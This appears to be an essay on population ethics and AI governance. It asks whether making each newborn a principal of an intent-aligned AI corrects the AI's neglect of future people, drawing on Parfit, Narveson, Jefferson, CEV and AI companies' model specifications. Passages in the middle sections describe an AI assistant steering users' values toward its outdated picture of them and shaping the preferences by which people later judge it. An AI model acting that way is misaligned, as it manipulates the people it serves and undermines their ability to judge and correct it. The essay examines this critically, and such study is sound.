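# Does Giving Each New Generation a Say in Aligned AI Correct Its Bias Toward People Alive Today?

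## Principals, births and the people who do not yet exist

Much research on AI alignment aims at systems that do what some person or group wants. Only people who already exist have wants that such a system can serve. People who will live in two hundred years cannot give instructions or complain about the results, so their interests affect the system only if someone alive happens to care about them. Each new generation could get a say as it arrives. Whether that would solve the problem is partly a question of AI governance and partly one of population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that determine who will live and how many people there will be.

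Suppose ten billion living people share control of a very capable AI and ask it to divide up the star systems its ships can reach. They have two plans to choose from. Under Estates, every living person receives an equal holding to keep as they like. Most of them want space, quiet and a long supply of energy, so few of the systems ever hold a town. Under Settlement, most of the systems go to new communities that raise children. A trillion people would ever live under Estates, and a thousand trillion under Settlement. These figures are invented, and only the gap between them matters. The living slightly prefer Estates, so the AI carries it out, and 999 trillion fewer people ever live than would have under Settlement.

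It isn't obvious that anyone has a complaint under Estates. The living got what they wanted, and children born later will grow up with plenty of room and can have their own say in what the AI does next. If something has gone wrong, it concerns the people who will never exist.

### Who the AI serves

A *principal* is a person or body whose wishes an AI's makers built it to serve. An *intent-aligned AI* is one that tries to do what its principals want, whatever that is. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguishes six things that an AI might align with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. Intent alignment corresponds roughly to the second, which he describes as "the agent does what I intend it to do". When King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn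 to gold, an intent-aligned AI would have understood that he didn't want this to happen to his food. But it would also have helped him ruin his neighbours if he had intended to, and Gabriel accordingly doubts that intentions should have the last word. Similarly, an intent-aligned AI has only as much concern for future people as its principals have.

*Inclusion at birth* is the rule that everyone becomes a principal when they are born. In the star case, the first baby born after the division would have the same standing as each of the original ten billion people. Unless people learn to live much longer, all ten billion will be dead in 150 years, and the AI will then answer only to people who had no part in choosing Estates.

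How much later principals' say matters depends on what is still undecided when they get it. *Lock-in* is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. If dividing the stars is such an event, later principals will inherit an AI with little left to decide.

### People who will exist anyway, and people who might not

*Present-generation bias* means giving people who do not yet exist less weight than living people, or none. It has two forms, and much of the confusion about whether it corrects itself comes from treating them as one.

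One form of the bias toward people alive today is to care less about people who will exist whatever anyone decides. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. If he had buried the glass, the same child would have walked through unharmed. Parfit sees no reason why the injury should matter less because the child does not exist yet. He also rejects economists' practice of discounting future effects at a fixed yearly rate. With a rate of 5%, he points out, a single death a year from now would outweigh a billion deaths five centuries away. (The factor is 1.05 to the power 499, or about 37 billion.) If each person becomes one of the AI's principals at birth, the wounded child can at least object to the injury as a principal.

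The other form is to give no weight to who will exist, or to how many people will. It shows up in *population choices*, the decisions that determine these things. The choice between Estates and Settlement is one, because it determines which children are born rather than harming a child who would have been born anyway.

Population choices are far more common than they seem, because each of us grew from one particular egg and one particular sperm. Parfit argues that if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later, that child would have been somebody else and you would never have existed. He quotes a woman who liked to wonder who she and others would have been if their parents had chosen different spouses, and says the answer is "No one".

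So any decision that alters when people meet, marry or go to bed will alter who is born. Parfit sorts decisions by how far this goes, and three invented women from a later essay, Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, show the sorting well:

- Ruth is pregnant. Without a painless treatment her child will die at forty, and with it the child will live to eighty. The same people exist either way, so this is a *same-people choice*.
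- Clare has not conceived yet. A child she conceives now would die at forty, and if she waits two months she will have a different child, who would live to eighty. One child exists either way, but not the same one. This is a *same-number choice*.
- Sarah can only have a child who would die at forty, and must decide whether to have one at all. This is a *different-number choice*.

Most people think that Ruth would wrong her child by refusing the treatment. Most also think that Clare should wait, but it is much harder to say why, because if she had a child now, that child would have a life well worth living and could have had no other life. Most would agree that Sarah does nothing wrong by going ahead.

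Three more terms classify people by whether their existence depends on such a decision. *Necessary people* will exist whatever is decided. *Actual people*, as the term is used here, exist because of what is decided, though Parfit uses "actual" more broadly for everyone who ever lives. *Merely possible people* would have existed had the decision been different. Ruth's child is a necessary person. If Clare goes ahead now, the child who dies at forty is an actual person, and the child who would have lived to eighty is merely possible. In the star case, the necessary people are the ten billion, the babies already on the way and some of those conceived soon after. If the AI carries out Estates, nearly all of the trillion people who follow are actual people, and nearly all of Settlement's thousand trillion are merely possible.

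Read strictly, this leaves very few necessary people in the far future. Even burying the glass might delay somebody's walk home and so change who gets born. Parfit responds that, in practice, we can ignore such effects when nobody can predict them and treat the decision as a same-people choice. That seems right for the broken glass, but it doesn't help with the stars, where the effect on how many people will exist is entirely predictable and is most of what is at stake.

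### Depletion and Conservation

Parfit illustrates the difficulty with a community that must choose between two policies for certain resources, Depletion and Conservation. Under Depletion, the quality of life will be slightly higher than under Conservation for the next two centuries, then much lower for many centuries, because people will have to find substitutes for the resources their ancestors used up.

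Parfit argues that Depletion injures nobody, although it looks like a straightforward injury to posterity. His argument again depends on conception. The choice between the two policies would change the details of daily life, so people would increasingly marry different partners, and even the same couples would have their children at different times. In the first years, most births would be the same under either policy. The share of people who owe their existence to the choice would then grow steadily, "like ripples in a pool", until after one or two centuries nobody in the community would have been born under both policies. Parfit asks those who doubt this how many of us could claim that we would still have been born if nobody had ever invented railways and motor cars.

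The bad effects of Depletion begin after two centuries, by about which time everyone who would have existed under either policy has died. So everyone who lives through the bad centuries would never have existed under Conservation. Their lives are worse than the lives that other people would have had, but still worth living. Some philosophers think that causing a person to exist can benefit that person, and on their view Depletion benefited these people. Others deny this, but they can hardly say that a life worth living is worse for the person who lives it than no life at all. Parfit concludes that, on either view, the choice is worse for no one who ever lives.

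This is the *nonidentity problem*: a choice may seem wrong even though everyone it leaves badly off would never have existed without it. Anyone who thinks Depletion is a bad choice has to explain why by something other than its effect on its apparent victims.

Philosophers disagree about what can make an outcome bad. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for some particular person. People who hold this view must say that Depletion does not make things go worse, and some accept that. On an *impersonal view*, an outcome can be better or worse without being so for anyone in particular. Parfit first suggested an impersonal principle: if two outcomes contain the same number of people, the one whose people have the lower quality of life is worse. This principle condemns Depletion as long as the two policies lead to the same number of births.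 In the essay he was finishing when he died in 2017, he called the appeal to impersonal principles a mistake and hoped to reach the same verdict from what he called a wide person-affecting principle. He continued to reject the person-affecting view defined here, which he called narrow.

Applied to space, the person-affecting view implies there is nothing to regret in Estates, because the living prefer it and the trillion people who come after them would not have existed under Settlement. Parfit's same-number principle does not apply, since the two populations differ in size by a factor of a thousand. An impersonal view based on total well-being would favour Settlement by a huge margin, provided the lives there are good, while one based on average well-being might not favour it at all. Whether inclusion at birth corrects the AI's bias therefore depends on what counts as a bias, and that depends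 on moral views about which careful people disagree.

### How people become principals today

Inclusion at birth is an assumption about how people might one day govern AI. The way people become principals of the systems now in wide use is very different.

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values and behaviour it intends for them. The document calls those whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and on whose behalf it should act, "principals". There are currently three types: Anthropic; operators, the companies and individuals that reach Claude through its programming interface, usually to build a product; and users, who talk to it. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on "their role in the conversation". Claude should trust the three roughly in that order, although users have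 some entitlements that no operator can remove. Users of Anthropic's Claude.ai must be over 18.

OpenAI has a similar arrangement. On 29 October 2026 it released a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a reorganisation around five values, including "faithfulness to human intent". The company writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The version from a year earlier (OpenAI, 2025) defined a developer as a customer of OpenAI's programming interface and a user as someone using a product made by OpenAI or built on that interface. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the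 new text with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them philosophically and practically similar.

Under both companies' definitions, a girl born today becomes a principal only when she first uses the product. That may happen in her teens, since OpenAI has separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, which its *Model Release Notes* date to December 2025. It may also never happen. If she does become a user, she ranks below the developer whose application she is using and the company that trained the model. She can direct the work she asks for, but she has no vote on what the AI does for everyone else. Principals are also not all replaced as human generations pass, since Anthropic is one of Claude's principals and a company can outlive its founders.

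The rule that everyone is included at birth looks much more like citizenship than like an account with a software firm. Some institution would have to give every newborn a share in directing the AI, presumably through a guardian at first, and keep that share from shrinking as the decisions get larger. Such an institution is imaginable, but the argument that the bias corrects itself works only if one exists.

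Neither company, however, is aiming at a purely intent-aligned AI. Askell and colleagues rank being broadly ethical above being helpful, and they want Claude to keep caring about people who are not its principals. When Claude negotiates for someone, for example, they want it to be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests. Future people might get similar consideration without representation. OpenAI's new version likewise asks for care towards those affected, but OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. Parfit's cases also make the phrase "those affected" difficult to apply, because the nonidentity problem raises the question of whether a choice affects the people it brings into existence or the people it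 keeps from existing.

### Two earlier answers about the unborn

In 2020, while considering an AI that serves people's interests instead of their intentions, Gabriel asked whose interests should count, and whether that includes only people now alive or also "those not yet born". A footnote adds that an AI aligned with the preferences of living people will show some concern for future people if the living care about them or have a stake in their welfare. Most parents, for example, care about their grandchildren. Gabriel expects such concern to weaken for more distant people, and so would rather base it on the idea that future people have value themselves and deserve consideration from those who design powerful technologies.

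Unlike inclusion at birth, this remedy would have the AI consider future people from the start. The wording also fits one form of the bias better than the other. "Not yet born" most naturally means people who will be born, and a rule to weigh their interests needn't include a view on whether there should be a trillion of them or a thousand trillion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about aligning very advanced AI, proposed that it act on what people alive today would want if they were wiser and better informed. He called this *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page from a wiki on AI alignment, gives the fullest statement of it used here. The AI would work out what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, and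 had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. It would then act to the extent that most of these improved people would want the same thing. Nearly all of them would presumably want not to be turned into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. It should not intervene on matters where they might never agree, such as pizza toppings. The proposal is meant for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on a complicated target, and emphatically not for anyone's first attempt.

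Arbital gives much the same reasons for leaving other mammals, intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe and the dead out of the starting group, which includes only existing humans. "The people who are still alive" is a boundary that everyone can see and agree on without a fight, because it includes everybody in the current political process. Those outside it, such as the late physicist Leo Szilard, can't protest or withdraw their support. Their exclusion also need not be final, because if the living, thinking clearly, would want to include them, the AI will find that out and do it.

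That list of excluded groups doesn't mention unborn people. A reader's comment below it does, through an imagined woman with many children who claims that the people who would have existed in future generations should get weight too. The reasons given for leaving out the dead apply only partly to the unborn, who can't protest now, though some of them will be able to later. CEV as defined also counts people only once, including just those alive at the time. Inclusion at birth keeps adding people, so newcomers are included by right and don't depend on what their predecessors would have wanted for them.

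CEV includes very young children, even though they have no more political power than the dead. Part of the reason Arbital gives is that they will "actually be present in the future", so it would be worse to shape that future without regard to their wishes. This reason could also apply to a child who will be born next year whatever the AI does, but it is much less clear that it applies to the people of Settlement, who will exist only if the AI chooses the plan that contains them.

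## The case that representation from birth is enough

A defender of inclusion at birth can agree that an intent-aligned AI neglects people who do not yet exist, and add that the neglect is only temporary. The defence has four premises:

1. The AI neglects future people because they have no say in what it does.
2. Everyone gets a say at birth.
3. An aligned AI updates its target, so that it serves whoever its principals currently are.
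4. Those principals can revise earlier decisions at a tolerable cost.

If all four hold, the neglect of each generation ends when that generation is born, and its members can then repair most of what their predecessors did to them. A girl born in 2090 will become a principal that year. Most other neglected groups, such as pigs, do not become principals simply because time passes.

The first premise is a familiar complaint about democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, some theorists argue that existing institutions systematically favour present interests because future people cannot take part in politics, which they call structural presentism. The imbalance of power is also lasting, since we can use up what people in 2190 will need and influence what they will want, while they can do almost nothing to us. Including people from birth doesn't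 remove that imbalance. But by 2190 the AI will take its instructions from them, and they don't need power over us if they can change whatever we left running.

### An AI that keeps up with its principals

The third premise looks true by definition, since an AI that kept obeying people after they died would no longer be serving its principals. In practice, builders could easily fail to make it true. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that even if people broadly agreed on values today, attitudes and laws would keep changing, so society would have to keep re-examining what AI may do.

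Three researchers at Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled what happens when an AI is slow to update. Each simulated user holds some values, V, and has a personal assistant with a picture of those values, M. At every step the assistant moves its picture a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

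Meanwhile, circumstances change, and so do the values that suit them. The user learns from experience, closing a fraction w of the gap to those values at each step. But the assistant pulls the user a fraction α of the way back towards its picture of who they were. For a single user and assistant, with circumstances drifting at a steady speed, the user ends up (α + λ)/(λw) steps behind the values that suit their circumstances.

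With the paper's default settings (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), the delay is 40 steps. Without the assistant's influence it would be 20, so the assistant doubles it. If the assistant updated its picture almost completely at each step, with λ close to 1, the delay would fall to about 22. So in this model, an AI that updates quickly does little harm.

When Tomašev and colleagues imposed a sudden, extreme change, users under weak influence recovered quickly, while those under strong influence stayed stuck with outdated values. The strongly influenced users also kept using their assistants heavily, because each assistant still agreed with its user and neither had adapted to the change.

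The model has a fixed set of users, so nobody in it is born or dies. A newcomer might do better than these users, because the AI has no earlier picture of her to steer her back towards. She might also do worse, if the AI relies instead on what it learned from her parents. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI changes the preferences by which people later judge it. An AI could therefore satisfy the third premise perfectly, always doing what its current principals want, partly because it helped raise them to want it.

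### What protects people before they arrive

Even on the defender's account, help comes late, so something has to protect future people until then. The overlap between generations is the natural candidate, since parents and grandparents are principals too, and most of them care what happens to their children.

This is close to a view that Howarth (2011), in *Intergenerational Justice*, calls presentism. Presentists deny that future generations have full moral standing and think we should weigh long-term benefits by how much living people care about their children and grandchildren. An intent-aligned AI would behave much as presentists recommend, so its treatment of future generations would depend largely on how far that care extends.

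People's concern for their descendants may reach further than it seems to. The philosopher John Passmore described a "chain of love", which *The Motivation Problem, Future Generations* (2019) discusses at length. Passmore accepted that people do not love their grandchildren's grandchildren, since "they cannot love what they do not know". But people who love their grandchildren hope that those grandchildren will have grandchildren to love, and to that extent they care about the later ones too. The grandchildren will eventually feel the same about their own descendants. People alive today therefore do not need to care directly about people five hundred years away, because there will always be someone nearer to them who does.

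The philosopher Ernest Partridge raised two objections to Passmore's chain. It seems to excuse people without children, and a parent's concern for later generations shrinks to almost nothing within a few generations. Gabriel also expects concern to fade this way. I think the second objection is weaker against inclusion at birth than against Passmore, because the AI does not have to rely indefinitely on the concern of its first principals. Each new generation brings its own concern for the next. That helps only if each problem can still be fixed once there is a generation that cares about its victims, which is doubtful for harms with a long delay.

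People can also care about the future for reasons that don't depend on particular descendants. Scheffler (2018) argues in *Why worry about future generations?* that our existing attachments give us reasons of love and of interest to want the chain of generations to continue indefinitely, and in good conditions. Someone without children could have such reasons.

Howarth (1992), in *Intergenerational Justice and the Chain of Obligation*, appealed to duty rather than love because he thought people's wishes might be "too capricious" to protect the future. His first principle is that people alive at the same time should get equal shares, other things being equal. His second is that it is wrong to leave others unable to meet their own obligations to third parties.

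He illustrated these principles with a society that lives on corn. Infants drink milk, which uses no corn. Adults eat some of the corn and plant the rest, which grows at a rate n for the next generation of adults. If the stock is S and the adults eat c, the next stock is (1 + n)(S − c).

Say there are 100 tonnes of corn, planted corn doubles each generation (n = 1), and 20 tonnes is just enough to give a generation lives worth living. (The numbers are mine.) Suppose the first adults want to treat their own children as equals but leave later people only the minimum. They can eat 60 tonnes and plant 40. Their children inherit 80, eat 60 and plant 20. The grandchildren then inherit 40, and they and every later generation eat 20 and plant 20.

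The first adults seem to have been fair to the only other people who exist. But their children will grow up and have infants of their own, who will be just as real to them and just as entitled to an equal share. With only 80 tonnes, the children must either eat less than the 60 their parents ate or wrong those infants, and the first adults are to blame for putting them in that position. The same reasoning applies however many generations the shortage takes to arrive. Every generation must therefore eat the same amount, and the most they can sustain is S × n/(1 + n), which here is 50 tonnes.

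This argument avoids the nonidentity problem. Parfit argued that Depletion is worse for nobody who ever lives, but Howarth can still object to it on behalf of the children alive when the community chooses it. Gheaus, in *The Chain of Love and Duty*, reaches a similar result by arguing that each living child has a right to be able to raise children justly, which requires that those children will be able to do so in turn. She admits that much depends on generations overlapping. If each generation appeared fully grown just as the last one vanished, she thinks it would perhaps not be unjust for one of them to use up everything.

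An intent-aligned AI will not enforce any such duty unless its principals want it to. Inclusion at birth helps a little, because it would give newcomers power as well as a claim, whereas the infants in the corn society have only a claim. But neither chain has much bearing on how many people there will be. Howarth holds the population constant and leaves fertility choices for another time. The children of Estates would have plenty of everything, including room to raise their own children, so neither Howarth nor Gheaus gives them a reason to complain that there are too few of them.

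### Why not decide for them now?

Someone worried about future people might prefer to protect them in advance by building a view of their interests into the AI. The defender has two replies.

One argument for waiting until people are born to represent them is that we would otherwise get their interests wrong. The philosopher Norman Care pointed out that we do not know what future people's wants, needs, hopes and fears will be. He was explaining why it is hard to care about them, but the same ignorance makes it hard to speak for them, and each generation is better placed than its ancestors to know what will be good for the next. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, we don't need to know who people will be to know that they will need enough to live on. Someone representing us in 1700 could sensibly have asked for clean water, but not for anything to do with the internet.

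The other reply is that we have no right to bind later generations, even if we know what is good for them. The classic source is Jefferson's letter of 6 September 1789, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, in which he asks whether one generation may bind another. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use something and enjoy what it produces without using it up. He thought the dead have no rights over the earth, so no generation can leave its successors a debt they must pay.

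He then calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. If everyone came of age together at 21 and died together at 55, they could bind themselves for 34 years at the start and for only one year at 54. In reality people come of age and die every day, so Jefferson ended the term when most of the adults alive at the time of the decision have died. Using a French mortality table, he calculated that this would take 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that no public debt should run for longer than that, and that every law and constitution should expire after the same time. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, would be "an act of force, and not of right".

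If a few worried philosophers persuaded the ten billion to choose Settlement and have the AI carry it out for ever, whatever anyone later wanted, future people would live under a plan they could never change, even though the philosophers had acted for their sake. Future people would be equally bound under Estates if dividing the stars is final. Jefferson's principle supports leaving decisions to newcomers only where there is still something for them to decide. It also condemns using up what they would have decided about, since he held that nobody may "eat up the usufruct of the lands for several generations to come".

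Jefferson thought the power to repeal laws was a poor substitute for having them expire, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal and sometimes corrupt, factions take over, and each proposal has to get past various checks. A bad law can therefore survive for a long time without majority support. This is a serious problem for the fourth premise, and it would favour expiry dates on an AI's decisions too.

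An AI might make revision easier, since it could presumably consult ten billion people without assembling them. *AI Finds A Way* describes work in which Koster and colleagues trained AI agents to propose new rules for a group and then had people vote on the outcomes. Such consultation would not address the problem of factions, and it would be less reassuring if the AI also chose which questions to ask.

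In his February 1790 reply, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison found the idea a great one but thought that constant renewal would have serious drawbacks. A government that had to be re-established every nineteen years would lose the respect that comes with age, encourage factions and risk a period without government. If property laws lapsed, most property rights would lapse with them, and as the date approached people would have less reason to work or invest. He also thought the living owed something to the dead, because they inherit improvements as well as debts. Some debts, such as the cost of repelling an invasion, serve the unborn as well as the living, and he thought the debt the United States then had might even mainly benefit posterity.

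His solution was tacit assent: if people born under a law do not object to it, we may take them to accept it. Otherwise, he argued, every law would need a new unanimous vote whenever someone came of age. Tacit assent makes inclusion at birth practical, because an AI can continue with existing plans until someone objects. But it also lets an AI count silence as approval, when people may be silent only because they don't know they have a choice.

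I think Madison has the stronger argument about the drawbacks, but Jefferson is right that the power of repeal alone can be worth very little. A defender of inclusion at birth needs a middle position, in which newcomers can reopen any major decision fairly easily and most things continue if they don't.

### A reserve that the next generation saves

Inclusion at birth does what its defenders hope in the following case. Four adults on an island control, by majority vote, an AI that manages a groundwater reserve that never refills. They all want to sell the water, so the AI pumps out 2% of what is left each year. One of them, Nora, is already pregnant, and her daughter Ida will be born whatever they decide. Ida becomes a principal at birth, but Nora casts Ida's vote until Ida is twenty.

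Over the years, two of the adults come to regret the pumping. They lose every vote by three to two, because Nora has an ally and also casts Ida's vote. When Ida turns twenty, she casts her own vote against the pumping, and it stops.

By then about 67% of the water (0.98 to the power 20) is left, and Ida can't get the rest back. But if the pumping had gone on for a century, only about 13% would have remained. The islanders gave Ida's interests too little weight, but they corrected this, though late, once she could speak for herself.

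This was possible because the decision was reversible, it did not determine who would join, the newcomer had enough influence to affect it, and she wanted to change it. It is easy to alter the story so that any one of these conditions is missing.

Suppose the islanders had sold the whole reserve in the first year, under a contract that nobody could cancel. Ida would have had the same vote at twenty, but there would have been no decision about the reserve left to make. Reversibility is often a matter of degree. In the original story, she could end the pumping but not undo what had already been done, so the longer newcomers have to wait for a vote, the less there is to save.

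Or suppose the islanders had considered using the water to found a second village, but decided to sell it instead. The children who would have lived there are never born. Ida could object on their behalf if she happened to care about them, but they will never vote, however long the AI goes on admitting newcomers. Estates raises the same difficulty on a much larger scale.

Ida's vote carried unusual weight because it was one of five and the others were nearly balanced. She had also been a principal for twenty years, and her vote helped to keep the pumps running in that time. Suppose instead that everyone in a large, stable population votes from twenty and dies at eighty. If all those alive at the start favour pumping and everyone born later opposes it, the opponents will take fifty years to become half the voters, by which time only 36% of the water will be left. If people live to a thousand,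 it will take 510 years, and less than 0.01% will be left. Longer lives would be wonderful in most ways, but they would make this correction very slow.

Finally, Ida has to want the pumping to stop. She may not, because she has never seen the reserve full and the water may have paid for her education. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people can become reconciled to deprivation and then want less than they are entitled to. Ida might think two-thirds of a reserve is normal, or she might like the money, as her mother did. Whether real newcomers tend to change what they inherit is partly an empirical question, and the effects of new voters and the lifespans of constitutions provide some evidence.

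## The view that people who are never born are owed nothing

In the version of the island story where the adults sell the water instead of founding a second village, the children who would have lived there are never born, so they never vote. This is a gap in inclusion at birth only if the rule leaves somebody out. On one long-standing view it doesn't, because a child who is never born has no interests for an AI to neglect. If that view is right, an AI can let its living principals decide how many people will exist without being biased toward those principals, and Estates needs no correction.

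### Making people happy and making happy people

The best-known statement of this view, Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), was written to defend utilitarianism. Critics had objected that a duty to promote happiness would oblige us to have as many children as possible, provided they would be happy on balance. Narveson replied that utilitarianism requires only that anyone who ever exists be as happy as possible, so it doesn't require us to add people.

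Narveson illustrated the mistake with an imaginary country, Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to increase greatly. The average will rise because a city of extremely happy Martians is joining the kingdom, but no Fervian will be any happier. He thinks the case for having a happy child makes the same mistake. If a child with a happiness of 2 joins N people with an average happiness of 1, the average rises to (N + 2)/(N + 1), but none of the N people has gained. The child hasn't gained either, because it was not less happy before being born.

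Narveson therefore concludes that the size of a population is "purely a matter of taste", except where more people would make others better or worse off. He also thinks we don't have to create people in order to do them good, just as the duty to keep our promises doesn't imply a duty to make as many promises as we can. He denies that a universe with people in it is morally better, as such, than an empty one. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* quotes his later slogan that we are in favour of making people happy "but neutral about making happy people".

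In *Genethics*, Heyd (1992) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of value. He separates future people, whose existence we can take as given, from potential people, whose existence depends on our choice. For Heyd, whether to move out of an asbestos house for the sake of children you are going to have is an ethical question, but whether to have another child is an ethical question only insofar as the birth would affect other people.

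Heyd's reason is that things are good or bad only for beings who can want or need something. He doesn't think this makes value subjective, because pain can be objectively bad even though it is only ever bad for someone. But since nothing has value without such beings, he argues, their own existence cannot have value either. He compares people to the metre rod in Paris, which cannot itself be measured because it is the standard for measuring everything else.

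This last step is weaker than the rest. Even if everything good must be good for someone, a life might still be good for the person who lives it, and Heyd needs a further argument to rule that out. He admits that neither side has a decisive argument. He also expects his theory to do little harm in practice, because people want children and depend on them for much of their own welfare. That is reassuring about ordinary families, but less so about settling other star systems, since living people could have all the children they want and still leave most of those systems empty.

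### Do possible people swamp the living?

Other people come to this view because they dislike the implications of counting possible people. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) criticizes an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues that there could be more than 10^23 future lives if humanity survives and spreads through space, so even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would be worth more than saving billions of people now.

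If each of 10^23 possible people counts as much as one of the roughly eight billion people alive, then lowering the risk of extinction by one part in twelve trillion is worth as much as saving everybody on Earth. Bentham's Bulldog (2025) defends the opposite view in *It's Good To Create Happy People* and suggests that the future could hold 10^52 people. With that figure, the reduction need only be about one part in 10^42. In an online comment, Barnett complains that living people become "a rounding error" in such sums and calls this "a ghastly moral stance".

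The choice of whom to count makes an enormous practical difference. Barnett would accept a year's delay in AI progress to lower the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay to lower it by one. Among eight billion people, one percentage point is worth 80 million lives on average, and he thinks that a decade without AI's medical advances would cost nearly a billion. But if 10^23 possible people count equally, one percentage point is worth 10^21 lives, and the billion hardly matters. (He has other reasons for favouring speed, including the difficulty of predicting effects over such long periods, but they don't depend on who counts.)

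This argument isn't enough to justify ignoring possible people. It is an objection to multiplying by the number of people and adding up the results, and one could give possible people some weight without doing that. Ignoring possible people also may not avoid astronomical numbers. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) considers a future in which people can copy their minds. If every copy is a continuation of the original person, people alive today could turn into a vast population whose members all count as necessary people, and the usual arguments about astronomical numbers would apply to them too. If copying amounts to death, those arguments would not apply. Someone who finds the sums ghastly when they count possible people should probably object when they count copies of existing people too.

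Barnett's concern extends beyond the living. In a comment welcoming Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch advanced AI, he says that we should usually benefit "the billions of people alive today, or people who will soon exist". The second group matters for inclusion at birth because it would give those people a say once they are born.

### Three versions and one dam

tlevin (2022), in *Common-sense cases where "hypothetical future people" matter*, recalls a student who said that what mattered to him was "kids going hungry today, not hypothetical future people". Being in the future and being hypothetical are different things, though, and the view comes in three versions depending on which of them is supposed to disqualify someone:

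- *Presentists* count only the people alive when the decision is made.
- *Necessitarians* count everyone who will exist whatever anyone decides, whether or not they have been born yet.
- *Actualists* count everyone who ever in fact lives, including those who owe their existence to the decision.

Suppose a village is deciding whether to build a dam. Ann is alive and would have to pay for it. Ben will be born next year whether or not the dam is built, and would benefit from a reliable water supply. Cal's parents will meet only if the dam is built, and Cal would have an illness so painful that his life would be worse than no life. The numbers stand for how well each life goes as a whole, and a life below zero is not worth living.

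| | No dam | Dam |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, alive now | 10 | 8 |
| Ben, born next year either way | 4 | 8 |
| Cal, born only if they build | never exists | −5 |

If each version adds up the welfare of the people it counts, presentists oppose the dam because Ann, the only person they count, has a welfare of 10 without it and 8 with it. Necessitarians also count Ben, and they support the dam because the total is 16 with it and 14 without it.

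Actualists cannot say who counts until they know what the village will do. If it builds the dam, Cal exists and his suffering lowers the total to 11, compared with 14 without the dam, so the village should not have built. If it doesn't build, Cal never exists and only Ann and Ben count, so the village should have built. Either choice turns out to be wrong once it is made. An actualist might settle for the smaller mistake, which here is not building, but that is an uncomfortable position for a theory meant to guide decisions.

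Only presentism holds that a person starts to count at birth. If the village delays its decision until Ben is born, only presentists will change their verdict. Inclusion at birth therefore suits presentism perfectly, because the AI starts serving Ben exactly when he starts to matter. For necessitarians and actualists, an AI that ignores Ben until next year is neglecting someone who already counts, and he may be born too late to get his dam.

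The claim that inclusion at birth leaves nothing to correct is fully true only if presentism is true. Presentism is the hardest version of the view to believe, because it gives no weight to the child who will step on Parfit's broken glass a century from now. Heyd is closer to the necessitarians, since he counts future people whose existence is given. His view still supports the more limited claim that nobody is neglected when the living choose Estates over Settlement, because nearly everyone affected by that choice is merely possible.

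### Miserable lives and happy ones

Most people think that the misery in Cal's life is a strong reason not to create him, but few think that a child's happiness alone gives us a similar reason to create the child. The philosopher Jeff McMahan named this pair of beliefs *the Asymmetry* in 1981. Presentists and necessitarians also have trouble with the first belief, because neither group counts Cal. They can object that his suffering would distress his parents, but that is surely not the main reason against creating him.

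Narveson defended both halves by arguing that we break a duty to prevent suffering only if someone suffers whom we could have spared. Parents who knowingly have a child like Cal break this duty because Cal exists and suffers. A couple who decide against having a happy child break no duty to make their children happy, because they have no child whom they have failed. Bennett (1978), in *On maximizing happiness*, gives much the same account of the miserable child, locating the wrong in the "real misery for an actual person". This is the actualist way of counting, and it has the same problem with the dam.

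Narveson noticed that if we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, the argument would imply that we break it by having almost any child, since we can foresee that almost no child will be as happy as possible. He concluded that there is no such duty. The Asymmetry therefore depends on which duties we have as well as on what it takes to break them.

Parfit thinks the Asymmetry cannot be right about what is good and bad for people. Suppose Sam will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. His life would be bad for him, even though never existing would not have been better for him, since there would have been no Sam. If coming into existence can be bad for someone in this way, it can also be good for someone who has a happy life.

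A defender can appeal to what people could complain about instead of what is good for them. Cal could complain, but a happy child who never exists could not. Parfit grants that this has some force. But we could avoid all complaints from new people by creating nobody, and he thinks other things matter too, because people with good lives have reasons to be grateful. He accepts that avoiding grounds for regret may matter more than giving people grounds for gratitude, but he considers this a difference of degree.

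Heyd appears to keep the second half of the Asymmetry but give up the first, because he puts creating people, whether miserable or happy, outside ethics. He expects us to remain reluctant to conceive a child who will suffer, but with a different justification, which on his theory has to come from the birth's effects on others.

### Choosing between populations

The view is hardest to accept when every option creates people and some options create people who are much better off. Depletion is the standard case. In *The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem*, Heyd accepts his position's implication there that an act that harms no one cannot be wrong. According to Parfit, David Boonin also defends this conclusion, though he agrees that such acts can make things go much worse. Boonin applies it even to an energy policy that makes us slightly richer but whose toxic waste kills tens of thousands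 of people five hundred years later. He admits that this is implausible, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

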